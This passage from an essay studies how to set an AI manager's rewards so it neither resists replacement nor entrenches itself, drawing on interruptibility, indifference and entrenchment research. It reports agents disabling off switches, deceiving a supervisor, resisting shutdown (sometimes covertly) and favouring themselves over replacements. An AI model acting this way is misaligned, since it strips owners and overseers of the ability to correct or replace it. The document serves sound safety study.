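- The agent gradually stops experimenting but still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- An order to interrupt the agent takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1.

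Sarsa fails the test. In the counterexample, an agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, but doing so takes it to a state where people can interrupt it and force a step with no reward. It can also stay where it is, get 0.9 a step and never be interrupted. With γ at 0.5, the first option has a value of 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if each visit to that state has at least a 50% chance of interruption. Staying has a value of 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state where it can be interrupted. A small change fixes this. In Safe Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one people forced on it.

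Sarsa's estimate is nevertheless correct. The cautious agent earns more as long as the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong count its behaviour as a failure because they regard interruptions as external to the task, which is reasonable when people are bringing a robot in from the rain. A permanent change of manager is harder to treat as external, because it affects everything the owner receives afterwards.

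The theorem's conditions also fit a firm badly. A bankrupt firm cannot return to every earlier state, and the owner's order to hand over would sometimes have to fail. One schedule that satisfies the theorem lets an order succeed with a probability of up to 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the limit is 90 percent after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000, but an agent that faces one handover decision a year will never come close to that many visits. A smaller c makes orders more reliable from the start but leaves the agent with less experience of its own decisions.

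### Agents whose actions people override

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, attributes the difference to whether the agent learns off-policy or on-policy. Overrides don't affect what the agent learns if it uses an off-policy method such as Q-learning. On-policy methods such as Sarsa need a modification because they learn about the policy the agent actually follows.

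Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this division doesn't predict the result. They distinguish the action an agent's policy selects from the action the world receives. Sarsa can use either one in its target. Virtual Sarsa uses the selected action and ignores overrides, as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that occurred, so it takes future overrides into account but ignores the possibility of one at the current step. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy that earns the most, take all overrides into account.

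In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. The reward in simulation is 0 if the agent does the task properly and 1 if it exploits a flaw in the reward function. The reward for the real task is 2 or 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt also used two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

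| Learning rule | Behaviour under supervision | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the real task and gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Tries to exploit the real task and gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Exploits the simulated task, where nobody intervenes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, then exploits the real task | 3 | Yes | No |

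*Results from Langlois and Everitt. The reward is for the task the agent chooses.*

The highest earner deceives its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call the two lowest earners arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. But those two also drink the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes their actions, whether a supervisor or damage they do to themselves. An AI manager that learned this way might not resist replacement, but it might also accept a cheap computing contract that made its decisions erratic. The designer can avoid this by treating self-inflicted damage as part of the environment and human intervention as an override. An owner would have to draw the same line between events the agent should plan for and events it should ignore.

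It is uncertain which of these agents a language-model manager would resemble. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to high rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. If a developer trains an agent on a firm's actual results, including those from the years after a handover, the agent will probably learn to count the chance of replacement even if its instructions specify V_A.

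Recent work on drones shows that an agent shouldn't ignore interruptions completely. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Langlois and Everitt to agents that see only part of their surroundings and rely on memory. In its simulations, a pilot or safety system sometimes steers the drone for a while and then hands back control. The agent's memory keeps updating during manoeuvres the agent did not choose, and the drone has more collisions afterwards. The best of three designs that record the interruption in memory reduced collisions after an interruption by 74 percent, without making uninterrupted flights worse.

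So an agent can leave interruptions out of its value estimates and still need to know when one has happened. If an owner tests a handover by letting humans run some branches for ten days, for example, the agent needs a record of what they changed before it takes those branches back.

### The indifference payment

Another way to stop the agent caring about p is to compensate it. If a human takes over, the owner credits the agent's score with V_A − V_H. The firm's value under the human contributes V_H, so the total is

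V_H + (V_A − V_H) = V_A

which is what the agent would have scored by staying. With Project A, the credit is 28 million and the total is 30 million either way. With Project B, the credit is 2 million and the total is 18 million. The credit exists only in the agent's score, so the owner doesn't pay it in cash.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general formula for compensating an agent whose goal changes at a known time. At the change, the agent receives the value it could have expected under the old goal minus the value it expects under the new one. They prove that an agent rewarded this way pursues the old goal as well as it can until the change, and the new goal afterwards.

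Their example is a robot that gives out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If its reward covers both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. With the payment, which cancels whatever it would gain at the bar, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

The indifference payment removes an AI manager's motive to resist replacement, because the agent scores the same whether it stays or goes. It also removes the motive to prepare for a handover. The manuals and trained deputy from the earlier example cost 0.5 million and raise V_H by an amount worth 3.1 million today. Under the weighted terminal value, the agent gains 3.1 million times p, so it spends the money if p is above 16 percent. Under the indifference payment, the agent gains nothing, because the payment falls by as much as V_H rises, so it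 doesn't spend the money however likely a handover is.

Reducing the payment weakens both motives. If the owner credits only half the gap, the agent with Project A loses 14 million instead of 28 million when a human takes over, so its motive to resist is half as strong. But its share of any improvement in V_H also halves, so it pays for the manuals only if p is above 32 percent.

With the payment, the owner also has the same average loss as with V_A alone. *Human Control* (2023) explains that an agent with this kind of compensation effectively assumes that a shutdown instruction cannot occur. The agent therefore builds Project A at any p. If the true chance of a handover is 80 percent, the owner loses 8.8 million on average.

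Orseau and Armstrong noticed a similar gap in their own approach when an agent can expect an interruption, as it can with a planned handover at T. If people interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m., or warn it beforehand, they want it not to resist and also to arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

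*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent may still avoid reaching the point where people can shut it down if the compensation equals what it expects once it is there. Suppose an annual review costs the agent 1 million in lost profit, while keeping the review off the board's agenda costs 0.4 million. A payment based on the firm's value after the review doesn't restore the 1 million, so the agent avoids the review. The owner also has to use the same estimate of V_A whether the agent stays or is dismissed. If the agent scores 30 million by staying but is credited up to 33 million when dismissed, it gains 3 million from being dismissed.

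### Scoring the agent as if it could refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that the method of Orseau and Armstrong works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. An AI manager that reads the board's emails would have both in its model. Hudson instead proposes letting the agent refuse changes without penalty, scoring each decision as if the agent will refuse, and adding a small bonus for accepting. The agent then has no reason to use resources to prevent a change that it could refuse without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing.

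Hudson tested this in a small grid world, where the agent went straight to its target and accepted shutdown requests on the way. A prompt-only version greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

For an AI manager, this has the same weakness as the indifference payment. The score is calculated as if the agent will stay, so writing manuals for a human doesn't raise it. Hudson answers that the original goal should cover any harm a shutdown might cause. The owner would then have to reward preparation separately.

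*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. It proves that no single reward, added up over time with discounting, can meet all five of a standard set of requirements for accepting human correction in every such environment. The proof covers an AI manager that maximises discounted profits plus a terminal value, though not Hudson's agent, because that agent considers only its immediate score. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on the terminal value alone to make the AI manager cooperate.

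### Fixing the weight in advance

The owner can remove the motive to resist and keep some motive to prepare by separating the weight in the formula from the actual chance of replacement. Let q be a number that the owner sets before the agent starts work. At T, the agent scores

(1 − q) × V_A + q × V_H

whether or not a human takes over. With q at 30 percent, Project A scores 21.6 million in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by staying. It still gains 30 percent of any rise in V_H, so the manuals are worth 0.93 million to it today and it pays the 0.5 million. The indifference payment is the special case in which q is zero. This proposal is a derivation from the formulas above, and nobody appears to have tested it on an AI manager.

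Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a method that could supply q. They replace an event that the agent can influence with a hypothetical one: whether the event would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. For their wristband robot, the default is to check everyone's ID. For a firm, q could be the chance that the board would replace an agent that ran the business in an ordinary, competent way. The actual agent's conduct then has no effect on q.

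The drawback of counting the chance of replacement is that someone has to estimate the firm's value at T both if the agent stays (V_A) and if a human takes over (V_H), although only one of these will happen. Later profits can be used to check only the estimate for whoever ends up running the firm, though if the agent stays, a trial handover could provide a check on V_H.

The weight can also become outdated. Suppose q is 30 percent and a regulator announces restrictions that raise the true chance of a handover to 80 percent. The agent still prefers Project A, which is now worth 7.6 million to the owner on average, while Project B is worth 16.4 million. The owner can safely raise q in response to outside news like this. But if the owner adjusts q based on how the agent behaves, the agent again has a reason to influence q.

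## Whether the agent is rewarded for making itself hard to replace

A manager can lower the chance of being replaced without resisting anyone, by spending the firm's money on things that no other manager could run as well. Economists call this manager-specific investment, and they call the resulting protection from dismissal entrenchment. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) gives the standard model. Its examples include a secretary whose filing system nobody else can follow and a railway executive who upgrades the line although shareholders would gain more from dividends. An AI agent that runs a whole firm has many more opportunities to make such investments, and its terminal value determines whether it also has a motive.

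### A manager who invests too much

Let I be the amount that the manager invests, c the cost of each unit, and B(I) the profit that the investment brings per unit of managerial ability. B rises with I, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the present manager has ability a and the best available replacement has ability a′, the firm is worth

a × B(I) − c × I

under the present manager and

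a′ × B(I + J) − c × (I + J)

under the replacement, where J is whatever the replacement adds. The investment is manager-specific, meaning that a is greater than a′. It is also irreversible, meaning that J can't be negative, because in the simplest version the assets have no resale value. The replacement would have invested less in the first place, so J is zero.

The manager and the board negotiate pay only after the firm has spent the money. Dismissing the manager won't bring it back, so the board compares what the finished assets earn under each person:

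gap = (a − a′) × B(I)

This is the replacement gap. A larger gap lets the manager demand more pay, though each extra million of gap adds less than a million of pay. The board dismisses the manager only if the replacement would do better by more than the board is willing to tolerate. A manager who owns a fraction b of the shares therefore chooses I to maximise

b × (firm value − pay) + pay

At the level of investment that is best for the firm, spending a little more barely changes the firm's value, but it widens the gap and so raises the manager's pay. The manager therefore invests more than that.

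Suppose B(I) is 20 times the square root of I, in millions. The abilities are 1.2 and 1.0, each unit costs 1, and the manager owns 5 percent of the shares and receives 30 percent of the gap as pay. The firm's value is then 24√I − I, which is highest at an investment of 144. The gap is 4√I, so the manager maximises

0.05 × (24√I − I) + 0.95 × 0.3 × 4√I = 2.34√I − 0.05 × I

which is highest when √I is 23.4, at an investment of about 548.

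| | Best for the firm | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 144 | 548 |
| Firm value before pay | 144 | 14 |
| Replacement gap | 48 | 94 |
| Manager's pay | 14 | 28 |
| Left for shareholders | 130 | −14 |
| Manager's pay plus share of what is left | 21 | 27 |

*In millions. Firm value is after the cost of the investment.*

The manager gains 6.5 million, while the amount left for shareholders falls by about 144 million. Shleifer and Vishny stress that managers can waste a great deal of money in pursuit of fairly small gains. A board that discovers the mistake still has no reason to dismiss the manager, because the finished assets bring in 562 million under the manager and 468 million under the replacement, and the difference is far more than the manager's pay.

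The result depends on the investment being irreversible. A replacement who could resell the assets at cost would cut the investment to 100, the best level for someone with ability 1.0, and the firm would then be worth 100 million whatever the manager had built. The manager could widen the gap only by raising the firm's value, and so would choose 144. A bigger ownership stake also reduces overinvestment. A manager with 10 percent of the shares invests 303 and leaves a firm worth 115 million before pay, while one with 20 percent invests 207 and leaves a firm worth 138 million.

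The investment can be intangible. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers prefer unwritten understandings to written contracts, because the firm keeps a written contract when the manager leaves, while an understanding may depend on the manager's personal reputation. They mention that the film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop working with Warner if its chief executive, Steve Ross, left. Such relationships may also explain why a firm's share price can rise when an executive dies suddenly, even if firing the same executive would have hurt the firm. A fired executive can take the relationships elsewhere, but after a death the firm probably inherits many of them and no longer pays the high salary.

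An AI agent draws no salary, but its developer charges for it. A developer that raises the price at each renewal in line with the replacement gap is in the position of Shleifer and Vishny's manager. It could design the product to widen the gap, for example by storing the firm's records in a form that only its own models can use well. An owner who rents the agent at a flat fee needs to worry mainly about the agent's own objective.

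### The same firm under each terminal value

Suppose an AI agent with ability 1.2 runs this firm for a flat fee, and its possible successor is a human with ability 1.0. The agent invests before T, all profits come after T, and we can ignore discounting.

| What the decision-maker maximises | Investment | Firm value if the agent or manager stays | Firm value if the replacement takes over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
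| V_A | 144 | 144 | 96 | 48 |
| V_H | 100 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| V_L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares plus pay that rises with the gap | 548 | 14 | −80 | 94 |

*In millions, after the cost of the investment.*

An agent with V_A as its terminal value isn't rewarded for entrenching itself. V_H is absent from its objective, so it wouldn't spend money to lower V_H or to raise it. Suppose the agent can build a pricing system in two ways, both worth $30 million if it stays. A human successor could get $12 million from the documented version and $2 million from the opaque one, which is $0.1 million cheaper to build. The agent builds the opaque version to save $0.1 million, ignoring the successor's $10 million loss, though the owner might suspect it of deliberately making itself hard to replace.

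Under V_H, the agent loses a million for every million it takes off the successor's value, so it builds the documented version. V_L doesn't depend on what a successor could do. An agent using V_L would also prefer the cheaper design if it had to build one, but it has little reason to build specialised systems.

Apart from V_L, each of these objectives is a weighted sum of the firm's value under the present manager (V_A) and under the replacement (V_H), with weights that add up to 1. The weight on V_H is 0 for an agent that uses V_A, 1 for an agent that uses V_H, and in between for the fixed-weight average from the previous section. For the manager in the worked example, dividing the objective by the 5 percent stake gives weights of 6.7 on V_A and −5.7 on V_H. An objective rewards entrenchment when the weight on V_H is negative. In this example, a weight of w on V_H leads to an investment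 of (12 − 2w)², which gives all three positive figures in the table.

### When the chance of replacement depends on the gap

An agent that gets no reward for the gap can still end up with a negative weight on V_H if its terminal value counts the chance of replacement, p, and the board is less willing to dismiss an agent whose loss would hurt the firm more. That reluctance is plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people who are able to switch a system off may still feel strong practical pressure to keep it running because they have no workable alternative.

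Write d for the gap and p(d) for the chance of replacement at that gap. The expected terminal value is

V_A − p(d) × d

If the agent lowers V_H without changing V_A, the gap d rises. The agent then loses more if the board dismisses it, but the board is less likely to do so. The agent gains only if its average loss, p(d) × d, falls, which requires a 1 percent rise in d to cut p by more than 1 percent. Suppose the gap is 10 million and the chance of replacement is 40 percent, so the average loss is 4 million. If doubling the gap cuts the chance to 25 percent, the average loss rises to 5 million, and the agent prefers the smaller gap. If doubling it cuts the chance to 15 percent, the average loss falls to 3 million, and the agent gains by making itself harder to replace.

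In the three-project example, an agent that takes p as fixed at 50 percent chooses Project B, which is worth 17 million on average, over Project A, which is worth 16 million. But suppose the board would hesitate to lose a system that only the agent can operate, so that choosing Project A cuts p to 10 percent. Project A is then worth 30 − 0.1 × 28 = 27.2 million. Even a small drop in p would change the agent's choice, since it prefers Project A whenever choosing that project brings p below about 46 percent.

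The weight on V_H is p plus d times the slope of p. If p is 40 percent, d is 10 million and each extra million of gap cuts p by 6 percentage points, the weight on V_H is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the weight on V_A is 1.2. The agent would therefore spend up to 1.2 million to raise V_A by 1 million, which is the same kind of overinvestment that the manager makes in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

How much p changes with the gap d depends on why boards dismiss agents. If the law sets the handover date, p doesn't change with d. Suppose instead that the owner gains something from dismissing the agent, such as a lower fee or relief from a legal risk, and that the board dismisses the agent whenever this benefit exceeds d. If the benefit averages 10 million and follows an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer, the chance of dismissal is e^(−d/10), with d in millions.

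| Gap | Chance of dismissal | Average loss from dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 61% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 28 | 6% | 1.7 |

*Gaps and losses in millions.*

The average loss is largest when the gap equals the average benefit of dismissal. The agent gains by making the firm easier to hand over when the gap is below that point, and by making a handover harder still when it is above. The danger of entrenchment therefore grows with the gap, and an owner has the best chance of preventing it early, before the firm depends heavily on the agent. The exact turning point depends on the assumed distribution, but the same pattern appears whenever very large benefits from dismissal are rare enough.

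The average of 27.2 million for Project A can overstate its value to the owner, because boards often dismiss a manager for reasons that the original estimate of V_A left out. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the agent develops a serious fault. With Project B, the board replaces a faulty agent with a human, so the owner gets 18 million if the agent is sound and 16 million if it is faulty, an average of 17 million. With Project A, a faulty agent makes only 3 million, but a human would make 2 million, so the board keeps the agent. The owner then gets 30 million or 3 million, an average of 16.5 million, and half the time has a faulty agent in charge. If the agent leaves its own possible faults out of its forecast, it still values Project A at 30 million.

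### When specific investment is efficient

A large gap doesn't prove that a manager is entrenching itself. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even if they make the manager harder to replace. They object to spending beyond the point where it benefits the firm.

The example supports this. If the chance of a handover is fixed at 50 percent, the best investment for the owner is 121, which is worth 143 million if the agent stays and 99 million if a human takes over. The gap is 44 million, almost as large as the 48 million that an agent using V_A would create. An owner who insisted on a small gap would have to give up most of the investment and most of the profit. The choice between V_A and V_H also matters little here, because the firm is worth 120 million on average either way. It matters much more in the three-project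 example, where the investments are all or nothing.

A more useful test is whether each project would be worth its cost if the agent could not change its chance of being replaced. Project A passes if the true chance of a handover is below 46 percent. The owner should also ask whether a less specific design would earn as much. The opaque pricing system fails this second test, because a documented version would cost only 0.1 million more.

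Even an efficient specific investment can hurt the owner if it gives somebody bargaining power. At the best investment in the worked example, the gap is 48 million, and the manager takes 30 percent of it, about 14 million, as pay. If the agent is rented, its developer could similarly raise the fee once the firm can't do without the model. The owner can deal with this most directly by agreeing the fee for later years before the agent builds anything.

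### How models act when they face replacement

Several 2026 tests show what models do when someone is about to stop, restrict or replace them. In the broadest, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated human gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 percent of the episodes where an agent resisted the change, the step the human needed never happened.

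Agents resisted more when they were hard to replace. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and it resisted in 10 percent of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54 percent, although telling the human about the notes would have been enough. In another comparison, agents blocked the human's preferred outcome in 24 percent of episodes when the fallback for their work had about a 30 percent chance of coping, and in about 16 percent when a rehearsed routine could cover the work. These results suggest that a large gap could lower p through the agent's resistance as well as the board's reluctance. But the researchers created the dependence in each scenario, so the results don't show that an agent would create it on its own.

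*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler shutdown requests by inserting them into recorded programming work and letting seven models check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Some put unfinished work first even after confirming the request. The tests measured whether an agent stops but did not examine what it had built beforehand.

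Models also give unreliable estimates of what replacing them would cost. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to assess the same software upgrades twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. Most models favoured their assigned system in both roles in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. As the installed system, they often cited switching costs that they dismissed as the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this bias in only 3.5 percent of scenarios, but in a separate test it accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with weaker results. Switching costs are part of the replacement gap, so an owner who lets the agent estimate V_H may get a figure that is too low if the agent favours itself, or too high if it accepts replacement too readily.

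The agent may also influence who succeeds it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models that had some say in how their successor was built. Base models left the successor under the operator's control 96 percent of the time. Models trained to identify with something that a successor could share went against the operator's instruction about half the time and made the successor their own continuation. A firm's agent could similarly recommend a newer version of itself. That might be a good choice, but it would leave the firm just as dependent on one developer.

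None of these tests measures how much effort an agent puts into making itself hard to replace. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) does warn about models that create conditions requiring their own continued use. The warning signs it lists for this are copying weights or behaviour into a successor, sabotaging a successor's deployment and making successors look inferior. An agent that simply builds a profitable system nobody else can run would show none of these signs.

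A simulated firm would be enough for a direct test. The agent would choose between two equally profitable pricing systems, only one of which a successor could run from a manual. In half of the runs, the agent would be told that the board ignores the cost of replacing it, and in the other half, that the board keeps any agent that would cost too much to replace. If agents chose the opaque system more often in the second group, that would be evidence of entrenchment rather than neglect.

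### Taking the smaller of V_A and V_H

An owner could set the terminal value to the smaller of V_A and V_H. Project A then scores 2 million, Project B 16 million and cash 10 million, so the agent chooses Project B. Making the firm harder for a human to run can never raise this score.

Using the minimum of V_A and V_H is the same as using V_H whenever the agent is the better manager, and it has the same drawback, which is that the owner gives up Project A even if the agent is certain to stay. The two rules differ only if the human would do better. If V_A is 8 million and V_H is 12 million, V_H credits the agent with 12 million even if it stays and makes 8 million, while the minimum credits it with 8 million. Under the minimum, the agent then has a reason to improve its own management, but none to improve V_H further.

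The minimum is also biased downward when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose V_A and V_H are both 100 million, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 20 million too high or too low. The smaller estimate then averages 90 million. Picking the highest estimate causes the opposite bias. Using the minimum therefore makes the agent too wary of projects whose value under either manager is hard to predict.

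*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tests a related rule for agents that finish a task and leave the surroundings to others. The agent's final reward includes the value that the next agents can expect, which is close to V_H. One version uses the average over all possible successors, and another uses only the successor who would do worst. In a small grid world where the agent had to leave a doll for others to use, it put the doll near most of them under the average version, and where the farthest agent had the shortest possible walk under the worst-case version. A firm built for the worst possible successor would be very simple, so an owner who uses the worst-case version should leave anyone they would never hire out of the set of successors.

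The same work points out that if the value left to others is negative, an agent may avoid ever finishing so that it never takes the penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent has some way to finish. For an AI manager, the simpler protection is to fix T by calendar date rather than let the agent set it by announcing that it is ready to hand over.

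### A penalty on the gap

Another obvious remedy is to subtract part of the gap from V_A. If the penalty is λ for each unit of gap, the terminal value is

V_A − λ × (V_A − V_H) = (1 − λ) × V_A + λ × V_H

This is the fixed-weight average from the previous section, with λ in place of q. The penalty therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses, and the agent still switches from Project A to Project B when λ reaches 0.46. If λ is above 1, the weight on V_A is negative, and the agent gains by managing badly to close the gap.

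A very small penalty is enough to stop the agent from neglecting its successor. The opaque pricing system saves 0.1 million and costs a human successor 10 million, so any λ above 1 percent makes the agent build the documented version. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world where two agents needed the same key to make a box. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key. Returning the key lowered its own reward by 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so it returned the key once it gave the other agent's reward a weight of just over 1 percent.

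Removing the manager's motive to entrench itself takes a larger penalty, because λ has to outweigh the negative weight on V_H. In the example with exponentially distributed benefits from dismissal, that weight reaches its minimum of −0.135 at a gap of 20 million, so an owner who keeps the expected terminal value and subtracts a further 14 percent of the gap would remove the motive at every gap. For the manager in the worked example, the penalty would have to be 5.7 times the gap, measured on the same scale as the firm's value. It would be much easier to stop rewarding the manager according to the gap.

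Rewarding the agent for what its successors can do may also make it interfere with changes it should leave alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) addresses this by comparing the agent's conduct with a baseline policy, so the agent becomes indifferent to future tasks that would have been impossible under the baseline. For example, if a new law will close one of the firm's product lines whatever the agent does, the agent should earn nothing for finding ways to keep the line open for its successor.

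### Limits on spending

Shleifer and Vishny suggest simple limits for firms whose boards can't judge each project. A head office can give each division a fixed budget or demand a higher return than the firm's cost of capital. In the worked example, a budget of 144 million would stop the overinvestment completely, but the board could set that budget only if it already knew the right figure.

A higher required return is less selective. If the firm charges the manager's share of profits as though each million invested had cost 1.95 million, the manager again stops investing at 144 million. But if the same charge applies to assets that any manager could run with ability 1.2, the manager invests 38 million instead of 144 million, and the firm's value falls from 144 million to 110 million. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that rationing prevents some good projects as well as entrenching ones.

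They also mention severance pay and protection from competitors for the job, both of which reduce a manager's need to become indispensable. Severance pay works on the same principle as the indifference payment for AI agents. For an AI manager's spending, a limit on irreversible projects seems more useful than a limit on all projects. The owner could let the agent buy standard equipment freely but require outside approval for any system that a successor could neither run nor resell.

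### Trial handovers

Most of these remedies need an estimate of V_H, and a trial handover provides evidence that the agent can't produce by writing a persuasive manual. Project A saves 3 million a year, so a two-week trial with it switched off costs about 0.12 million, which is small next to the 28 million gap the project creates.

Tests with programming agents show how to measure a handover. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent partway through a task, froze its files and gave them to a successor. They repeated this at 181 points, with and without a record of what the first agent had done. Successors that had only the files took a median of 49 to 175 steps, depending on the model. Written notes cut this by 20 to 46 percent, and the full log cut it by 57 to 59 percent. The share of problems solved rose less consistently. An owner who checks only whether the successor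 can do the job would therefore miss much of the effect of a poor handover, which is the extra time the successor spends working out what the previous manager did.

The result also depends on the successor. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models either the most recent part of another agent's history or an organised summary of the same length. The summary helped all six find the relevant code. It raised five models' average scores for continuing the work but lowered Kimi K2's. A successful handover to another model is therefore weak evidence that a human could take over, and the trial should use the kind of successor the owner has in mind.

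An agent that knows which branch the owner will test can prepare that branch and neglect the others. The owner can prevent this by choosing branches at random and giving little notice. The harder problem is that the trial measures V_H, but the board also learns from it. If a successful trial makes the board more willing to dismiss the agent, the agent may benefit if the trial fails. The owner can't credibly promise to ignore the results, but can give the agent enough credit for a successful trial to outweigh the higher risk of dismissal. With the exponential distribution, 14 percent of any rise in V_H would be enough. Someone other than the agent should run the trial and keep its records. When models in *SurvAIval* resisted while assessing themselves, they did so covertly in 65 percent of cases, for example by submitting a biased recommendation.

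### Rewards that depend on the successor's results

Executives who must keep their shares for some years after leaving have a stake in how well the next manager does. An owner could similarly hold back part of the agent's score until a successor has run the firm for two or three years. Project A would then score about 2 million after a handover and Project B about 16 million, and nobody would have to estimate V_H in advance.

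On its own, this doesn't stop the agent from influencing p. If the agent stays, its score reflects V_A, so an agent with Project A still gains 28 million by avoiding dismissal. The owner could solve this by permanently giving a few randomly chosen branches to human managers and basing a fixed share of the agent's score on those branches' results. The agent would know a handover was coming but couldn't prevent it or choose the branches. This only works for a firm with many similar branches.

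Results under a successor also reflect the successor's ability and effort. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* warns that a manager may free-ride on a replacement's work, and finds that later vesting of pay reduces this free-riding. An AI manager that ran a firm badly could score well because an excellent human successor rescued the firm. Comparing the successor's results with those of similar firms would remove the effect of industry-wide luck, but not the effect of differences between individual managers.

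*Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2007) shows that a manager can be harder to replace when a successor would inherit their strategy. In the model, a replacement is just as good at carrying out the existing strategy, but outsiders learn less about the newcomer from the results because somebody else chose it. The newcomer therefore has less reputation at stake and needs more pay to work hard, so the board may keep a manager who has performed poorly. If the firm changes strategy, the old manager has a reason to want the new one to fail, since failure would make the original choice look better. An AI agent may not care about its reputation, but its developer probably does. A reward that depends on how well the successor does would give the developer a reason to help with the handover.

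Hiemann (2020), in *Accrual Accounting in Performance Measurement and the Separation of Ownership and Control*, makes a more basic objection to paying managers in shares. Managers know more than owners about the state of the business, and their effort is hard to observe. In Hiemann's model, a manager with shares can exploit that advantage. The best scheme instead bases pay on the firm's cash flows, adjusted for later effects. It treats past costs as sunk and assumes that later managers will make good decisions under their own contracts, which is itself a continuation policy. The objection may be weaker for an AI agent, for which effort is not obviously a burden, but its information advantage could be much greater.

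Another difficulty is that the owner may have retired the agent long before the results arrive, and a retired model can't learn from them. The later score would affect behavior only if the agent's instructions described it and the agent acted on them, or if the developer used the results to train later models. It is probably more practical to make part of the developer's fee depend on how the firm performs in its first two years under a successor that the developer didn't supply. The owner would need to agree this with the developer before the agent starts work, while the developer is still competing for the contract.
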